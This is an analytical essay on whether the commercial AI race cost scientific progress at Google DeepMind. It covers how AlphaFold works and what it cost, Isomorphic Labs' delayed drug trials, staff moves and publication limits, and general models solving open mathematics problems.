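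The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or around 5% to 7% of the delay. A postponement shorter than the delay is to be expected, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals are still training their models.

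The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and nobody can check it yet. It also measures only the time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal or misuse, that could be worth more than the 2 or 3 days. The delay might also persuade another laboratory to do the same, though by early December it was too soon to tell.

Even so, the figure supports what Hassabis says about coordination. He would have liked AGI to arrive ten or twenty years later, but a six-week delay at one leading company would postpone it by less than a week. If every leading laboratory stopped its large training runs for the same six weeks, the delay to AGI should be much closer to six weeks, because no rival would be using the time to move ahead.

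## Whether more time in the lab would have produced more science

Hassabis thinks a slower path to AGI would have produced many more systems like AlphaFold. Whether he is right depends on what made AlphaFold possible and on how much science Google gave up to build chatbots.

### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports around 100,000 proteins with known shapes and billions with known sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the sequence alone.

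AlphaFold begins by searching databases for related proteins, many from other species, and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and it uses each table to update the other 48 times. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.

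A second part of the network turns these tables into a shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into place. The result goes back through the whole network several times to refine it. AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its prediction is at each position, so biologists know which parts to trust.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold in 2020 at CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public. CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. John Moult, who co-founded the competition, considers a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, 25 points above the next best predictions. Its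 typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up.

The result was so good that CASP's organisers worried DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the judges, tested AlphaFold on an extra protein from an ancient group of microbes. His laboratory had tried for ten years to work out the protein's shape from X-ray data and failed, so there was no answer to copy. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, his team worked it out from the data in half an hour. The organisers announced that AI had solved the problem of predicting protein structure for many proteins.

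DeepMind first planned to let scientists submit one sequence at a time and receive the predicted shape by email. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026), an essay on what science lost to the chatbot race, describes a documentary scene in which Hassabis does some arithmetic on his phone during a meeting. At about ten seconds each, the 200 million known proteins would have taken one machine 63 years, but a thousand machines could finish in just over three weeks, and he proposed folding them all. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins, according to a note on Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). By April 2025, more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

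Like Lupas, many of them use a predicted shape as a first guess to help interpret an experiment. Dubach's best example is the nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, which he says researchers solved within months of AlphaFold's release. The complex is an assembly of about a thousand proteins, though he calls it a protein, and researchers modelled it by combining AlphaFold's predictions with microscope images. Scientists who study malaria or Chagas disease, which attract little money from drug companies, also get free structures that they might never have been able to afford.

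Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold also does much worse on proteins that take their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

### The steps of drug discovery that remain

Knowing a protein's shape helps with an early step in making a drug. Before that, researchers have to work out which protein to target, and they can't learn from a structure alone whether blocking it would help a patient. Afterwards they need a molecule that binds tightly to the target and leaves most other proteins alone. The molecule must also reach the right tissue and stay there long enough to work without poisoning the patient, and researchers then have to test it on people.

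AlphaFold 2, the version that won in 2020, predicts only the protein. It can leave a correctly shaped gap for a zinc atom without predicting the zinc, but it doesn't show where a drug molecule would sit or how tightly it would bind. Most drug candidates fail later, in trials, often because acting on the target doesn't treat the disease. Dubach reports that a drug company executive told Hassabis that the developers of almost every new drug would probably have used AlphaFold at some stage, but that could be true even if AlphaFold doesn't make trials any shorter.

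### What AlphaFold cost

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, an AI chip. The main training took about a week and fine-tuning about four more days, for a total of about 34,000 core-hours. Google charged outside customers about $8 an hour for eight cores, so one run would have cost a customer about $34,000. The team trained five versions of the network, which would bring the total to about $170,000 if each took the full eleven days.

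Dubach puts the cost of training AlphaFold at "somewhere under $1 million". He is right, but his own figures, 128 chips at $32 an hour each for eleven days, come to $1.08 million. The AlphaFold paper gives 128 as the number of cores, and each chip has two. His hourly price also seems to be the one Google charged for a block of 32 cores. Both mistakes overstate the cost, so correcting them helps his argument.

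For comparison, he cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. By these estimates, GPT-4 cost about 460 times as much as all five AlphaFold networks.

These sums leave out most of what it took to make AlphaFold, including failed experiments, an earlier version that DeepMind entered at CASP in 2018, and years of salaries for a team whose paper has 34 authors. The GPT-4 estimate has similar gaps. But AlphaFold also depended on a public archive of protein shapes that biologists had built over decades, with each entry representing months or years of laboratory work. Neither DeepMind nor any language model company had to pay for that work.

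Dubach concludes that scientific AI depended on who worked on what, and that money was never the bottleneck. He is clearly right about AlphaFold's computing bill. But a lack of suitable data and tests also seems to have been a bottleneck. Protein folding had a huge archive of reliable examples, a precise measure of success and a regular blind test. Few problems in medicine have all three. Nobody has a comparable archive of what 100,000 different drugs do to a tumour, and more time for AI researchers would not by itself have created one.

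### Google's scientific output since the merger

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company Hassabis founded inside Alphabet in 2021, released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. AlphaGenome, which followed in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation would change gene activity, including mutations in the 98% of the genome that doesn't code for proteins. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing method CRISPR, asked Hassabis about using it to find and fix the mutations behind a disease. He said it was probably not good enough yet.

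AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses Gemini models to write candidate programs. Another program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying certain small grids of numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. Dubach writes that it sped up part of Gemini by 23%, "recovering 0.7% of Google's total compute", but Google reported these as separate results, and the 0.7% came from a better way of assigning jobs to machines in its data centres.

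Dubach presents this work as what Hassabis's teams achieved when Google left them alone to do science. But AlphaGenome, AlphaEvolve and the drug engine he praises all appeared more than two years after ChatGPT, and AlphaEvolve could not exist in its present form without Gemini, which came out of the race. Some of his other examples are older, such as the protein database and DeepMind's experiments in controlling the plasma inside a fusion reactor. Google evidently kept doing science during the race, though it might have achieved more without one, and nothing on the list has yet become as widely used as AlphaFold 2.

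#### The drug programmes

Isomorphic is the closest thing to a test of Hassabis's wish, because it uses AI for medicine and has no chatbot to run. Its drug design engine, IsoDDE, estimates where a molecule will bind and how tightly. In the hardest tests, on structures least like those in the training data, it placed the molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar structures. The company ran these tests itself, and the engine is proprietary.

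Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront in 2024 to work with Isomorphic, and Novartis paid $37.5 million. Johnson & Johnson joined them in January 2026. In November, MSD agreed to combine its data with Isomorphic's engine for cancer research (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). Isomorphic also designs its own drugs, and planned to license them to other companies after early trials, according to Fortune (2025).

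None of those drugs has a public trial date. Hassabis's forecasts for the first trials have moved as follows.

| When he spoke | When he expected the first trials |
|---|---|
| 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Declined to give a new date |

The first two rows come from Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). The third comes from a Bloomberg interview that Dina (2026) summarised in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*. Hassabis said the company was on track with its submissions to regulators and would have more to announce in 2027. He also said it had more than 20 programmes under way and wanted to build a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results from the laboratory stage but did not publish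 the data.

The first forecast was therefore wrong by at least eleven months, and the second will be wrong too unless a trial begins within weeks. Drug companies often miss such dates, and five years from founding to first trial would not be unusual. But Isomorphic had the best protein models and, by May 2026, $2.7 billion from investors. If it still couldn't reach patients quickly, the chatbot race probably wasn't the cause, though it may have taken some of Hassabis's attention, since he ran both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind until August.

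### Staff moved to products and publication slowed

The best evidence that the race led to less science concerns the AlphaFold team. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had disbanded the team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, some to Gemini. Almost a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, two of the 2021 paper's 34 authors, had by then spent years leading work on Gemini.

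Not everyone who moved gave up science. Google confirmed that others had gone to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and some had joined Isomorphic. A team that has solved its problem also has less reason to stay together. But Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science work, said, "The strategy has evolved." For nine years the laboratory had chosen "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. It now also builds Gemini-powered systems to help scientists in general. At the same time, it was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on agents.

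Google DeepMind's products also compete with its research for chips. This matters more for research that needs large general models than for projects the size of AlphaFold, which was trained on 128 older cores in eleven days. Google has far more chips than that and could spare them if it chose to.

#### Limits on publishing

Google DeepMind also became slower to share its research. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter reviews and more bureaucracy for research papers (recounted in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. Researchers said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

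Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the design in that paper, so the new rule was an obvious response from Google's point of view. But it also meant that the next idea of that kind might stay inside one company for longer.

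Researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI staff move, think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who want to publish, according to Fortune (2026). They saw that more people left as the rules tightened, but rivals were also offering a lot of money at the time.

The embargo was for generative AI, and a six-month delay would do little harm to biology even if it applied there. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 matter more for medicine. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, although it had released the code for AlphaFold 2, and biologists complained that they couldn't check or build on the work. It released the code six months later, for non-commercial use only. These restrictions protected Isomorphic's drug business, which would have had the same reason for secrecy even if nobody had ever released a chatbot, because narrow scientific AI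 also becomes a commercial technology once it can design drugs worth billions.

#### Dubach's larger figures

Dubach argues that the industry's spending shows it has badly misjudged its priorities. Some of his numbers are sound. He says training AlphaFold cost less than OpenAI spends on running its models for a day. He puts OpenAI's spending on running its models at $2.3 billion for 2024, or about $6.3 million a day, which is several times his high estimate for AlphaFold.

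Other figures he gives are wrong. He writes that the $2.3 billion was 15 times the cost of training GPT-4.5, but he also puts that cost at more than $500 million, which makes the ratio less than five. He says big technology companies spend 75 times as much on AI as the entire US federal science budget, which he puts at $3.3 billion a year. The National Science Foundation alone receives about $9 billion. His $3.3 billion is close to what the government has spent on non-military AI research, not on science as a whole.

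The corrected figures still show companies spending far more on commercial AI than on scientific AI, but that doesn't mean the money would otherwise have gone to science. Investors paid for data centres because they expected chatbots and coding tools to earn a return. Without those products, they would probably have put most of the money into some other business.

### What the race paid for

DeepMind's early freedom depended on Google's profits. Axios observed that Google's cash let the lab's scientists do speculative research without worrying much about revenue. Google therefore had to protect its profits to keep funding this research, and in 2022 its managers believed ChatGPT threatened those profits.

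Dubach takes this argument seriously and answers it with the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Its scientists invented the transistor and won several Nobel prizes while the monopoly shielded them from competition. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, Bell Labs' research staff fell from roughly 1,300 to 500 by 2002. Dubach concludes that DeepMind already had funding from search advertising but lost "the institutional focus".

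History supports Hassabis's account of how competition can damage a research laboratory. It doesn't show that Google could have protected DeepMind from commercial pressure by ignoring ChatGPT, because Bell Labs declined after its owner, AT&T, lost the monopoly that funded it. If chatbots had taken much of Google's search business, DeepMind's scientists might have lost their protection anyway. His case is strongest if the threat to search was exaggerated, but we can't know what would have happened if Google hadn't responded.

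The AI boom has also brought money directly into medicine. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, the two largest investments in any biotechnology company that year. Jensen noted that the second came while the wider AI industry was stumbling, so investors may have been backing AlphaFold's record more than the fashion for AI. Still, before ChatGPT, a company with no drug in trials would have struggled to raise $7.1 billion in a year.

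### General models that do science

Hassabis planned to keep general systems in the laboratory, expecting narrow ones to deliver the science. General models have since done science themselves, most clearly in mathematics.

Google DeepMind has tried both specialised and general AI models on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024, two systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the questions into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Gemini, a general model, solved five problems from their ordinary wording within the contest's time limit, enough for gold.

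AI then moved from contest problems to research problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by then. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total per result was about $1,000 to $11,000, still less than the cost of a single AlphaFold training run.

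That price leaves out the cost of training the model. The best argument for the race is that commercial customers justify the expense of a general model, which scientists can then use for very little money. Nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model just for open problems in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the effect by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal models.

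None of these results cures a disease. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, though he expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find some eventually. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Drugs take longer to check because doctors have to give them to patients and wait.

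The results in mathematics therefore answer only part of Hassabis's case. They show that the race produced science as well as chatbots, and they suggest that holding back general models for a decade would have delayed some remarkable discoveries. A laboratory of the kind he imagined would have had its own general models, and might have made these discoveries later without selling anything. But it would have needed governments to pay for computing on the scale that customers and investors now pay for. It is still unknown whether general models will overtake specialised ones in biology too, but Kohli's change of strategy suggests he expects them to be at least useful there.

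### "Maybe cured cancer"

Hassabis made his remark about curing cancer in August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT came out. No drug that researchers began designing in late 2022 could realistically have cured cancer by then. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval. At that pace, a DeepMind drug that entered trials on the day of ChatGPT's release would be approved in mid-2033. The study also found that only about 5% of cancer drugs that entered trials were eventually approved.

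Some drugs do move much faster. Imatinib, for a form of leukaemia, entered trials in 1998 and worked so well that US regulators approved it in 2001. It turned a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for decades. But it treats only a few of the hundreds of diseases that people call cancer, and most of the others have different causes.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that Isomorphic's programmes led to 20 cancer drugs that all entered trials, each with a 5% chance of approval. On average one would be approved, and the chance that none would be is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If AI doubled each drug's chance of approval, the average would rise to two and the chance of no approvals would fall to about 12%. Two approvals would be a superb result for a young company, though still a long way from curing cancer.

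The remark makes more sense on his preferred path, in which AGI arrives around 2040 or 2050, because fifteen or twenty-five years is enough time for several generations of drugs. He also qualified it with "maybe" and "or something like that", so it is unfair to treat it as a forecast.

Trials can't become much shorter just because a computer designed the molecule. Doctors still need to see whether patients live longer, which takes years when a treatment works. AI could help more by sending better candidates into trials, so that fewer fail. No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug, though other companies' candidates are further along than Isomorphic's. In July, Bilodeau (2026) looked at some of the most closely watched candidates in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

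### Evidence that could settle more of the argument

Google's records would show how many chips and researchers it assigned to science in each year before and after 2022, and which scientific projects its managers refused or cut short. If science received a smaller share of Google's chips and researchers but more of them in total, both sides could claim some support, and the list of abandoned projects would matter more than either number. A promising successor to AlphaFold that lost its staff to Gemini would be strong evidence for Hassabis's view, but he has not named one.

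Google can be compared with laboratories outside the race, such as David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which designs new proteins. The group had no chatbot to launch and has kept working on narrow systems. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and Jumper. Groups like his have done excellent work since 2022, but nothing on the scale of AlphaFold. If they had produced several advances of that size, that would suggest Google lost a great deal by turning to products. The comparison is limited, though, because these groups have much less computing power than Google.

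Isomorphic's trials will help show whether more time in the lab would have produced better treatments. If its drugs succeed much more often than the usual one in twenty, then a lack of good protein models was holding medicine back, and a decade spent improving them might have saved many lives. If they succeed at the usual rate, the harder problem is knowing which proteins to target, and more systems like AlphaFold would have helped cancer patients less than Hassabis hopes.
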